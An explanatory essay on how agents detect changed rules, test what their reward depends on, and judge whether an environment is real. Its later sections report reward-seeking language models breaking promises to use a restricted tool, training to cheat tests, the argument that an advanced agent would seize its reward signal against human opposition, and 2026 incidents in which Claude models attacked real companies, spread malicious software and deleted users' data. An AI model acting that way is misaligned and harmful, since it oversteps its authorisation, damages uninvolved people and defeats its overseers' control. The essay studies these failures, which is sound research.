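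The guarantee is weaker for short experiments. Chernoff concedes that the rule gives as much weight to an estimate based on a few observations as to one based on many, so unlucky early results can lead the experimenter to choose uninformative tests. In simulations where the error rate was about 5%, a rival method that chose experiments by approximate information gain did better.

Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, extended Chernoff's approach to changes that can come at any time. They prove that no method can have a worst-case delay much below $\ln\gamma$ divided by the largest divergence that any action offers. Their method gets close to this limit when false alarms are very rare. The agent uses recent data to estimate what kind of change has occurred, takes the action that would best reveal it, and occasionally acts at random.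 These random actions correct wrong estimates, and their share of the agent's time can shrink. Keeping that share fixed at ε would slow detection by a factor of about $1/(1-\varepsilon)$.

Many existing systems check for changes by retrying their actions in rotation. If only one of ten actions has changed, nine tenths of those retries give no evidence of the change. Huang and colleagues instead treat evidence of a change as a reward and let a standard learning algorithm find the action that produces the most of it. They also restart this search at regular intervals, because otherwise the algorithm settles on the action that gave the most apparent evidence before the change and rarely tries the others.

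### What it costs to stay alert

These detection methods assume that every observation is equally easy to get, but an agent performing a task also loses reward when it retries an inferior action. Forced exploration means retrying apparently inferior actions at a fixed minimum rate so that the agent can notice changes in them. The rate can be chosen using the two levers.

For lever B, the divergence is

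$$D_B = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.4}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.6}\approx 0.55.$$

With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the agent needs about 6.9/0.55 = 12.5 trials of B, or 13 in round numbers. Suppose it pulls B on a share ε of its steps. Each retry costs 0.2 while B is worse, so a run of 10,000 steps needs a budget of $2{,}000\varepsilon$ for retries. After the change, it takes $13/\varepsilon$ steps to collect 13 trials of B, and each step on the wrong lever costs 0.3. The total is

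$$2{,}000\,\varepsilon+\frac{3.9}{\varepsilon}.$$

The total loss is lowest when ε is about 4.4%. The agent then notices the change after about 300 steps and loses roughly 177 in all, half from the retries and half from the delay. If the change comes halfway through and the agent never retries B, it loses 0.3 on each of the remaining 5,000 steps, or 1,500 in all.

The figure of 177 was calculated in advance. If the change comes exactly halfway through a run, the agent switches to B and then has to keep retrying A, losing 0.3 each time. Its total loss is then about 190.

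If B never changes, the agent loses 88 by retrying and gains nothing. Retrying at this rate is worthwhile only if the chance of such a change is above about 6%, though a lower rate would be worthwhile at smaller chances. Small changes are harder to detect and less worth detecting. If B rose only to 0.62, the agent would need about 70 trials to notice, and it would lose 106 even at the best retry rate, compared with 100 if it ignored the change.

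### Algorithms and their limits

The product of the two parts of the budget, $2{,}000\varepsilon$ and $3.9/\varepsilon$, is 7,800 for every ε, so an agent that halves its retries doubles its delay. Aurélien Garivier and Eric Moulines proved in 2011 that every learning algorithm has a trade-off of this kind.

Their result concerns bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. Regret is the reward the agent loses compared with always taking the action that is best at the time. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, give the bound as follows. If an algorithm has regret $R$ over $T$ steps in a problem that never changes, then there is a problem with at most two changes in which its regret is at least

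$$\frac{cT}{R},$$

where $c$ is a constant. When nothing changes, good algorithms can keep their regret to the order of $\ln T$. They manage this by almost never taking the inferior actions, so they can miss an improvement in one of them for nearly the whole run. An algorithm that guarantees regret of order $\sqrt T$ whatever changes can't also achieve $\ln T$ in easy problems. For a million steps, $\ln T$ is about 14 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

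*A Near-Optimal Change-Detection Based Algorithm for Piecewise-Stationary Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2019) tightened the worst-case limit from $\sqrt T$ to $\sqrt{NKT}$, where $K$ is the number of actions and $N$ is the number of periods between changes. The worst-case loss from watching for changes therefore grows with the number of actions and how often they change.

The best algorithms come close to this limit. Most combine an ordinary bandit algorithm with a change detector and forced exploration, and restart learning after an alarm. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) splits their regret into the parts due to delay and retries, as in the lever example, and the part due to ordinary learning. In the table, which draws on Besson and colleagues, $A$ is the number of actions and Υ is the number of changes.

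| Algorithm | How it deals with change | Regret, up to a constant | Must know Υ in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window UCB | Uses only recent results | $A\sqrt{\Upsilon T}\,\ln T$ | Yes |
| CUSUM-UCB | Looks for drift away from an action's early average; retries actions at random | $\sqrt{\Upsilon AT\ln T}$ | Yes |
| M-UCB | Compares the older and newer halves of an action's recent results; retries on a schedule | $\sqrt{\Upsilon AT\ln T}$ | Yes |
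| GLR-klUCB | Tests whether two average rewards fit the record better than one | $\sqrt{\Upsilon AT\ln T}$ if all changes are large | No |
| AdSwitch | Retries discarded actions in bursts long enough to reveal a change of a randomly chosen size | $\sqrt{\Upsilon AT\ln T}$ | No |

The last column is important in practice because an agent rarely knows in advance how often its environment will change. CUSUM-UCB and M-UCB must also be given the size of the smallest change they have to detect. GLR-klUCB doesn't need this, but its guarantee gets worse in proportion to $1/\Delta^2$, where Δ is that size. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) makes retries less frequent as time passes and restarts the schedule after each alarm, so the designer doesn't have to guess the number of changes.

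An agent can sometimes skip forced exploration. If the rewards of all actions change at the same moment, the agent can detect the change from the action it is already using. If rewards can only fall, a neglected action can't become the best one by improving. In either case, regret of order $\ln T$ is possible again, but the designer has to know that the environment behaves this way.

### Language-model agents and unannounced changes

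A language-model agent has no built-in retry rate, so it has to decide when to doubt what it has learned. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models do this, whereas most other tests of such agents use rules that don't change.

The benchmark has 256 episodes set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In one, the agent supervises a factory. For each work order it can keep the current sequence, rearrange the work on the same line, authorise overtime or move the job elsewhere. It sees eight measurements per order, and a hidden rule based on three of them determines how good each choice is. The rule may add up the three, require all of them to pass a threshold, require any one to pass, or check them in order of priority. The agent knows that these four types exist but not which one applies.

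Each episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 test cases and see exactly how good all four choices would be in each. These probes don't lower its score. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. A different measurement replaces one of the three relevant ones, and one of the remaining two reverses its effect.

The agent keeps the results of its probes, but only the scores for the cases it has already decided. It can therefore see that its performance has dropped, but it can't use those cases to work out the new rule. Calibrated accuracy is 0% for random choice and 100% for perfect play, with partial credit for nearly optimal choices.

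| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Different probes per episode | Earlier probes repeated after the change | Score for identifying what changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 10.3 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 7.0 | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 16.0 | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 5.5 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 0.7 | 10% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 13 | 0.1 | 10% |
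| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | 1.0 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 5 | 0.2 | 6% |

Calibrated accuracy fell in all six models that had learned something useful before the change. The average drop was 27 points in the first batch after the change, and by the last two batches each model was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level.

The environment contains no noise, so a different answer to a repeated probe would prove that the rule had changed. Four of the eight models repeated at most one probe per episode. In 36% of episodes across all the models, the agent described the rule identically before and after the change.

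Wang and colleagues then varied the conditions for seven of the models, leaving out Gemini. Removing the change raised calibrated accuracy by an average of 6.2 points for the six models in their main comparison and 5.3 points for all seven. Leaving the decided cases visible, so that evidence built up without probing, raised it by 9.4 and 10.3 points respectively. The models could therefore learn more from evidence they were given than from evidence they collected themselves.

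Results varied widely around the average. DeepSeek gained 14.7 points when the rule stayed the same, while GPT-6 Sol gained only 0.6. With the decided cases visible, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3.9 points lower. It made fewer than half as many probes and almost never repeated one, so it may have kept relying on outdated evidence.

Forcing the agents to probe before every batch didn't improve their accuracy. The seven models' average number of probes rose from about 43 to 63, but accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average, which could be chance. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell by 7.9 points. Under normal conditions, DeepSeek made the most probes and repeated probes the most, but finished third.

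Models that probed more still tended to have higher calibrated accuracy, with a correlation of 0.92 across the eight models. But capable models may simply do more of everything, so the forced-probing test is better evidence about whether probing improves accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker agents choose uninformative cases to probe, though they didn't measure the quality of the probes directly.

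One example shows an agent making a good probe and drawing the wrong conclusion. In the factory, the correct response to a rising production rate was milder action at first, but stronger action after the rule changed. GPT-6 Sol tested two cases that differed only in this measurement, and the results showed the new rule. It still chose the most drastic option for an order with a steeply falling rate, got almost the lowest possible score, and described the old rule at the end of the episode.

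Models identified 11% of such reversals, compared with 34% of replacements, in which different measurements began to matter. A reversal is harder to identify because the agent has to get the direction right both before and after the change. Three human judges also found the stories behind the reversals less plausible than those behind the replacements, so some of the models' reluctance to infer reversals may come from reasonable background knowledge.

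The results show that learning a rule and noticing that it no longer applies are different skills. They don't show how well the best current agents would do, because the eight models don't include the strongest ones, such as GPT-6 Astra.

### A real change, or a model that was always wrong?

In most environments, results are noisy, so a single surprise is weak evidence of change. Kummerfeld and Danks point out that even a one-in-a-million event will eventually happen under fixed rules. They recommend acting on a collection of anomalies that is implausible under the old model, as detectors like CuSum do.

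A run of surprises can also mean that the agent's model was never right. Suppose B paid off in 4 of 10 trials during training and now pays off in 9 of 10. Its rate may have changed, or it may have been 65% all along and the agent was unlucky at first. The full record is about 19 times more probable with separate rates of 40% and 90% than with a single rate of 65%. GLR-klUCB makes this comparison. With 100 early trials, of which 40 paid off, the ratio would be about 150. An agent with few early trials therefore can't be sure that the rate has changed.

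A model can also fail because the agent has entered a situation it never trained on. A robot that learned to drive on dry floors may slip on a wet one, even though the physics hasn't changed. The most direct check is to repeat an old test under the old conditions. If the robot drives normally back on the dry floor, its model was incomplete. If it slips there too, something has changed, though the cause could be its tyres or motors. Using the data alone to work out which part changed is an unsolved problem, according to *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*.

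Whether a rule has changed or only the value of a variable depends partly on what the model includes. In an example from Kummerfeld and Danks, a light switch stops working during a power cut. If the model contains only the switch and the light, the rule connecting them has changed. If it also contains the power supply, the rule is the same and one variable has a new value. An agent can respond by re-estimating its old model from recent data, which is quick, or by adding the missing variable, as the simulated robot did when it ran into a fence. The larger model will still work during the next power cut, but the agent has to find the right variable and collect data on it.

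Treating a change as noise can do serious harm. Kummerfeld and Danks describe how Canadian fishery scientists estimated the number of cod from how much fishing boats caught for a given effort. The scientists assumed that this catch rate had a fixed relationship to the cod population, which was true from 1962 to 1974. Then boats got better equipment, crews learned where to look, and the shrinking cod population gathered in dense pockets, so catches stayed high as the fish disappeared. Two scientific surveys with standardised nets, which were in effect probes, gave much lower numbers. The scientists didn't know how to reconcile the figures, so they averaged them. The result was still far too high, and the fishery collapsed in 1992.

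## How can an agent test what its reward depends on?

An agent can predict its environment perfectly and still be wrong about its goal. If two features always occurred together when it received reward in training, it can't tell from that experience which one mattered. To find out, it has to encounter one feature without the other, which it can sometimes arrange by experiment. But an agent that investigates where its reward comes from may also discover that it can control the signal directly.

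### The red door and the red window

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes an agent trained to go through mazes to a red door, the only red object in each maze. Each training episode ended when the agent reached the door. The agent now faces a maze with a blue door and a red window. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit every training episode equally well, so the training data don't change the odds between them.

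If episodes in the new maze still end at the true goal, the agent can test a hypothesis by walking to an object and seeing whether the episode ends. Suppose the agent gives the door a 70% chance of being the goal and the window 30%. The door is 5 steps away, the window is 4, and the two are 6 steps apart. The expected number of steps to the goal is

$$\text{door first: } 5+0.3\times6=6.8, \qquad \text{window first: } 4+0.7\times6=8.2.$$

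The agent should try the door first, although the window is nearer. With these distances, it should try the window first only if the chance that the door is the goal is below about 58%.

The agent might also be able to ask a human what the goal is. If the agent knew the goal, it would need $0.7\times5+0.3\times4=4.7$ steps on average, so a reliable answer is worth up to 2.1 steps. If the human is wrong one time in ten, the answer is worth about 1.5 steps. Asking is worth more if visiting the wrong object could do damage.

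The agent may visit both objects and find that the episode continues. Because training episodes ended on arrival, the agent never learned whether it was supposed to reach the door or stay there. If it receives no reward signal in the new maze, it can't learn which object is right by waiting at the door, because nothing it sees depends on the answer. Suppose 100 steps remain, each step at the right object earns 1, and there is still a 70% chance that the door is the right object. If we ignore walking time, staying at the door earns 70 on average and knowing the right object earns 100, so the agent should be willing to spend up to 30 steps asking which object is right.

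If the agent can't ask, it may do better to divide its time. For example, if $n$ steps at the right object have a total value of $\sqrt n$, spending all 100 steps at the door yields 7.0 on average, while spending 84 there and 16 at the window yields 7.6.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

These calculations assume that the agent tracks several possible goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't require this, and a trained agent often behaves as if it had only one goal. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

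In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

Another of their experiments closely resembles the door and the window. An agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape. The training reward was correct, but it gave the agent no reason to prefer shape to colour.

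These agents had no memory and did not learn during the test, so they couldn't use the most obvious clue, that reaching the end of the level no longer brought a reward. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) shows one such agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

More varied training can prevent the error. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20%.

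But a few informative levels aren't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three grid games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels and reaching it is worth at most 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 per level on average, which gives training little signal to correct it. In two of the games, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough.

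Abdel Sadek and colleagues then used a second program to choose training levels where the agent's score was far below the best possible. If the mouse ignores the cheese, this program keeps choosing levels with the cheese away from the corner, so the agent doesn't have to find for itself the levels that reveal what its reward depends on.

The researchers proved that, with ideal training, this approach prevents goal misgeneralisation. In practice, it usually did better than ordinary training. With the most advanced version, the agent learned the right goal even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels separated the two goals, but this version had to be given the best possible score for each level. When it had to estimate that score, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. The method also requires a correct reward in the unusual levels, which designers may not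 have thought about.

### When features come apart

Model splintering is Stuart Armstrong's term for what happens when the concepts behind a goal stop fitting the world. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, he describes an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people labelled "happy" and unsmiling people labelled "sad". At first, the expression and the word always agree. When the AI gains the ability to change the words, it can produce an unsmiling face labelled "happy", and its original goal no longer determines whether to follow the expression or the word.

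Observations without rewards can still help, because they show which features vary separately. Armstrong gives the example of pictures with one handwritten digit above another. The training pictures show either two zeros, labelled 0, or two ones, labelled 1, so a classifier could use the top digit, the bottom digit or any of hundreds of curves within them. Unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one would show that the two digits can differ, which makes it useful to consider each digit as a separate explanation for the labels. These pictures wouldn't show which digit the labels refer to.

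Armstrong and colleagues applied this idea to CoinRun. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward information. Their algorithm, ACE, compared observations from these levels with the training data and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The researchers then compared four agents on 50,000 levels.

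| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both possible rewards | 65.4% |
| Asks a human which reward is correct | 71.7% |

The human chose between two pictures, one for each possible reward, which gave the agent one bit of information. Even without that bit, the agent did better by pursuing both goals, much as the agent in the maze should be ready to visit both objects. Standard training's success rate was less than 4 percentage points higher than the simple rule's, which also shows how easy it is to overrate a misgeneralising agent.

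Armstrong and colleagues suggest that ACE could scale to a full solution to goal misgeneralisation, but they tested it on one game and the algorithm is proprietary. Also, the human's answer helped only because ACE had already included the right goal in its list of possible goals.

### When the reward signal itself is a possible goal

In training, the reward signal arrives with every reward, so an agent could learn to seek the signal itself instead of what the designers meant it to indicate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that reward tampering, or interfering with the process that produces reward, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation.

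In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would have reason to investigate this possibility. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Throughout the agent's experience, the camera's reading has matched the number on the box.

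The argument has six premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does. It therefore considers both that reward follows the box and that reward follows the camera.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply, whichever is true.
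5. If no theoretical argument rules out gaining lasting control of the signal, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do so.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

The first four premises lead to an experiment. The agent holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.6, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The camera supplies the reward, so the agent receives 1 and from then on tries to control what the camera sees.

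The test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose 1,000 steps remain, the box would normally show 0.6, and the agent loses one step's reward by testing if the box hypothesis is right. If the camera hypothesis is right, the paper raises the reward by 0.4 at every step, or 400 in total. The test is then worthwhile if the camera hypothesis has a probability above about 0.15%. With only two steps left, the probability would have to exceed 43%. This is why Cohen and colleagues consider myopia, which means making an agent care only about the near future, a possible safeguard.

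Under the last two premises, a faulty experiment becomes a catastrophe. The agent can always use more energy to make the camera slightly safer from accidents and human interference, so it would compete with people for every available resource. But each premise could be false. For example, an agent that has only ever seen chess positions might strongly favour the hypothesis that reward comes from winning over a more complicated one about the computer that records the wins. Designers might also make the signal physically impossible to reach.

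### What the experiment can and cannot show

The paper test separates two predictions about the next number the agent will receive, but it does not show what the designers wanted. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the observed reward, which reaches the agent, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task people have in mind. This distinction allows for a "report" hypothesis, in which the box's number is what matters and the camera's number is only a report of it that can be false.

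| Hypothesis | Camera has a clear view of 0.6 | Paper showing 1 covers the box |
|---|---|---|
| Box: the agent receives the box's number | Receives 0.6 | Receives 0.6 |
| Camera: the agent receives the camera's number, and that is the goal | Receives 0.6 | Receives 1, a success |
| Report: the box's number is the goal, and the camera reports it | Receives 0.6 | Receives 1, a false report |

An agent can't tell any of these hypotheses apart during normal operation. Covering the box would refute the box hypothesis, and so would a leaf blowing in front of the camera by chance. But the camera and report hypotheses predict the same number in every experiment and differ only in whether that number is worth having. Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute" the idea that the signal itself is the goal.

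If a cable instead carried the box's number directly to the agent, covering the camera would leave the reward at 0.6 and refute the camera hypothesis. But the agent could still be unsure whether the goal was the number in the cable or the number in its own memory. It can test each link in this chain except the last, because every reward it receives must pass through that link.

The experiment therefore gives an agent a reason to control the signal only if the agent already counts the number it receives as success. An agent that held the report hypothesis would learn from the same experiment that paper can fool the camera, and would have a reason to keep the view clear. Armstrong accepts in the AXRP interview that the signal-seeking interpretation always fits the training data best. But he believes that designers can rule it out relatively easily, and that the next most plausible interpretation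 would be close to what people want. He says he hasn't proved this.

### Do trained agents aim at reward?

All six premises presuppose that the agent chooses actions in order to receive reward. Turner (2022) challenges this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the common training methods he has in mind, reward changes the network so that it repeats the kinds of decisions that came before the reward, and those decisions need not involve any thought of reward.

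Turner imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever an agent puts trash in a bin. The agent learns to recognise trash, pick it up and throw it away. Later it realises it could press the button itself. Doing so would reinforce button-pressing and make the agent less likely to put trash away in future. An agent that cares about trash therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, and no particular reason to run Cohen's experiment.

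Turner also responds to the argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, pointing out that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, training an agent to get reward also trains it to reach red objects.

The CoinRun experiment supports this part of the reply. The agents ran to the right even when doing so earned nothing, so they weren't pursuing reward, and they weren't pursuing the coin either. An agent that doesn't aim at reward may still aim at something its designers didn't intend, and Turner's argument doesn't remove that danger.

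In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning to predict the environment. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly plans to maximise reward, would seize control of its reward signal, but he doubts that real systems will resemble it. He also says he hasn't analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

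Some tasks require an agent to study its reward. Cohen's example is an agent that must play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to treat reward as evidence of what counts as success and test what produces that reward. A VariBAD agent searches for a hidden goal in a similar way. These examples show that useful training can teach an agent to look for the source of its reward, but they don't prove that the agent would extend its search to the hardware behind the signal.

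### Testing what a language model is aiming at

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated the case Turner had left open. They asked whether a language model does what its developers want or what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its work, will reward. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as what the developers want matches what the model believes will be rewarded.

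Telling a model what the grader prefers is an unreliable test, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that answer. The researchers therefore used further training on invented documents to change what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another copy to believe the reverse. They then measured how far the models followed the grader by comparing the two copies' behaviour.

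In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
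|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. In coding tests, the preference for the grader's style over users' or developers' also tended to grow during training. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

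These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more sensitive to what it thinks earns reward. They don't show that the models value reward for its own sake, since a model might please the grader to protect some other goal. They also don't show that a model would tamper with the signal, for example by covering a camera, which is very different from following a grader's supposed preferences. But they do remove one reason to be confident that trained models won't care where reward comes from.

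### Asking people and deferring to them

Another reply to Cohen and colleagues is to build agents that remain uncertain about what humans want and treat reward as evidence about it. Such an agent holds something like the report hypothesis. It would gain nothing by covering the camera, because that would destroy evidence without improving the world, and asking a person would be a natural probe.

Asking for help works only if the agent can tell when to ask. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a CoinRun agent that could ask for help from a second agent, which had trained with randomly placed coins. Asking improved the first agent's results. But when it asked because it was unsure of its next action, it usually did so at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than asking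 when unsure.

The agent's internal state apparently didn't represent the coin, so the agent couldn't use that state to tell when to ask whether it should collect the coin. To check what a good asking strategy could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained one directly on the test levels. With access to the screen, the strategy asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With access only to the original agent's internal state, it asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges.

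Asking a person still leaves the agent relying on a signal, which is now the person's answer. An agent that aims to receive approving answers could try to influence the person or the record of what the person said. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is supposed to learn whether people want rocks or diamonds, but gets more reward by changing its own reward function and avoiding correction.

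Some designs can remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. The agent can judge its plans by its current reward function, so that rewriting the function brings no benefit. It can also base reward on its best estimate of the state of the world instead of a sensor reading, so that fooling the sensor doesn't help. These designs assume that the trained agent pursues the objective its designers gave it. They don't cover a network that has learned a different goal in training, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

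## Can an agent tell whether its environment is real or simulated?

Agents do much of their training and testing in simulations, where a deleted file or a crashed car harms nobody. An agent that then moves to the real world may keep acting as if it could do no harm. Whether the environment is real is a hidden variable, and an agent can investigate it by looking for results that are more likely in one case than in the other. In 2026, several language-model agents in security tests checked badly, or not at all, whether their environment was real, and attacked real companies and people.

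### What makes a test informative

By Bayes' rule, the result $e$ of a probe multiplies the odds that the environment is real by the likelihood ratio $P(e\mid\text{real})/P(e\mid\text{simulated})$. A probe is informative if its result would be much more likely in one case than in the other.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that its environment is real. It opens a well-known website, which would look right 99% of the time in reality and 90% of the time in a good simulation. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so the probability that the environment is real rises only to 10.9%. The agent then checks the site's security certificate, which depends on a secret key that only the site's owner should have. If this check succeeds 99% of the time in reality and 1% of the time in a simulation, the ratio is 99 and the probability rises to 92%.

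These numbers depend on the kind of simulation. A closed network of copied websites would probably fail the certificate check. But some simulations use a language model to invent the output of every command, and that model can write that the check succeeded. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) quotes Claude Opus 5 considering this possibility in a simulated test. To detect this kind of simulation, an agent needs a problem that is hard to solve but whose answer is easy to check, such as factoring a long number.

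No test can rule out a perfect replica, which by definition gives every result with the same probability as reality. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so no result changes the odds that the environment is real. The agent has to rely on its prior, which should be very low for a replica of the entire internet because building one would be very difficult.

A vaguer hypothesis is that the environment is a simulation that could show the agent anything. Every result is compatible with this hypothesis, but the agent would be wrong to leave its odds unchanged for that reason. The hypothesis should lose probability whenever the observed result was more likely in a real environment. For example, if the simulation hypothesis gives each of ten possible results a 10% chance, and the observed result had a 90% chance in a real environment, the odds should shift towards reality by a factor of 9.

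### Why a small chance of harm can be enough

An agent doesn't have to think that its environment is probably real before it has reason to stop. Let $p$ be the probability that it is real. If continuing gains 1 in a simulation and does harm $L$ in reality, continuing is worthwhile only when

$$(1-p)>pL, \qquad\text{or}\qquad L<\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If the chance that the environment is real is 5%, an agent should continue only if the harm in a real environment is less than 19 times the benefit in a simulated one. At 1%, the limit is 99 times. Suppose breaking into a stranger's computer is 1,000 times as bad as finishing an exercise is good. An agent that is 95% sure it is in a simulation then expects continuing to do net harm of about 49 times the exercise's value. It should stop unless the chance that the environment is real is below about 0.1%.

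The agent could also try to find out whether its environment is real or simulated. A conclusive test would be worth up to 0.95 to this agent, because it could then finish the exercise in the 95% of cases where that is safe. If the agent can reach the operator, asking is an obvious test to try.

For many tasks, it doesn't matter whether the environment is real, because the same action is right either way. A coding assistant should take care of its user's files even if it suspects the user is simulated. Hacking exercises are unusual because the attack an agent is assigned to carry out in a simulation would be seriously wrong in the real world.

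### The 2026 incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises with fictional targets. Each model had to break into its target and retrieve a secret piece of data. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the models lacked the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's released models.

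Anthropic studied three of the cases in depth:

- Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet and kept calling it simulated. It released harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a company's database. It never tested systematically whether its surroundings were real.
- An internal research model of similar ability lost its target when the target machine shut down on schedule. It ran many tests, wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped after recognising a real company's name.
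- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It accepted that the company was real but hardly questioned whether it was authorised to attack it, and it copied and deleted users' data.

In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work because of another configuration mistake.

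The false statement about internet access gave the models good reason to start with a low probability that the environment was real. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic advises evaluators to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. An agent can follow an instruction whether or not its environment is real, but a false claim affects its beliefs and makes it more likely to misread what it finds.

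In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew this explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs. It now thinks they reasoned in a biased way and were willing to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models, so outside checks matter. It has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff, but METR doesn't appear to have published any findings on the incidents yet. An October review by METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew only on the company's August risk report.

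### Failing to test

On five occasions, Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet but set the question aside because its next step would work either way. This was reasonable because all five steps were harmless. But the model didn't properly return to the question when its plan became dangerous. At one point it wrote that releasing its software on the real internet would not be acceptable, and then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Anthropic calls this negligent, partly because an exercise was unlikely to include much of what the plan required, such as looking for money to pay for an account.

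Opus 4.7 failed to test a different variable, whether it was authorised to access the company system it attacked. When researchers interrupted replays of the attack to ask whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, and 75% of the time it said its access was authorised. Yet it raised the question of ownership or authorisation in its own reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

The model's answers to a more open question show why it should have checked. On average, it gave a 47% chance that the company had an arrangement with the organisers, a 27% chance that someone had built the system for the exercise, and a 25% chance that the company was real and uninvolved. At those odds, continuing is worthwhile only if the harm of attacking an uninvolved company is less than about three times the benefit of continuing when the target is part of the exercise.

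Asking who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's working system, would have exposed the problem. When researchers put these questions to Opus 4.7, it answered every time that the authorisation did not cover such a system.

### Misreading the evidence

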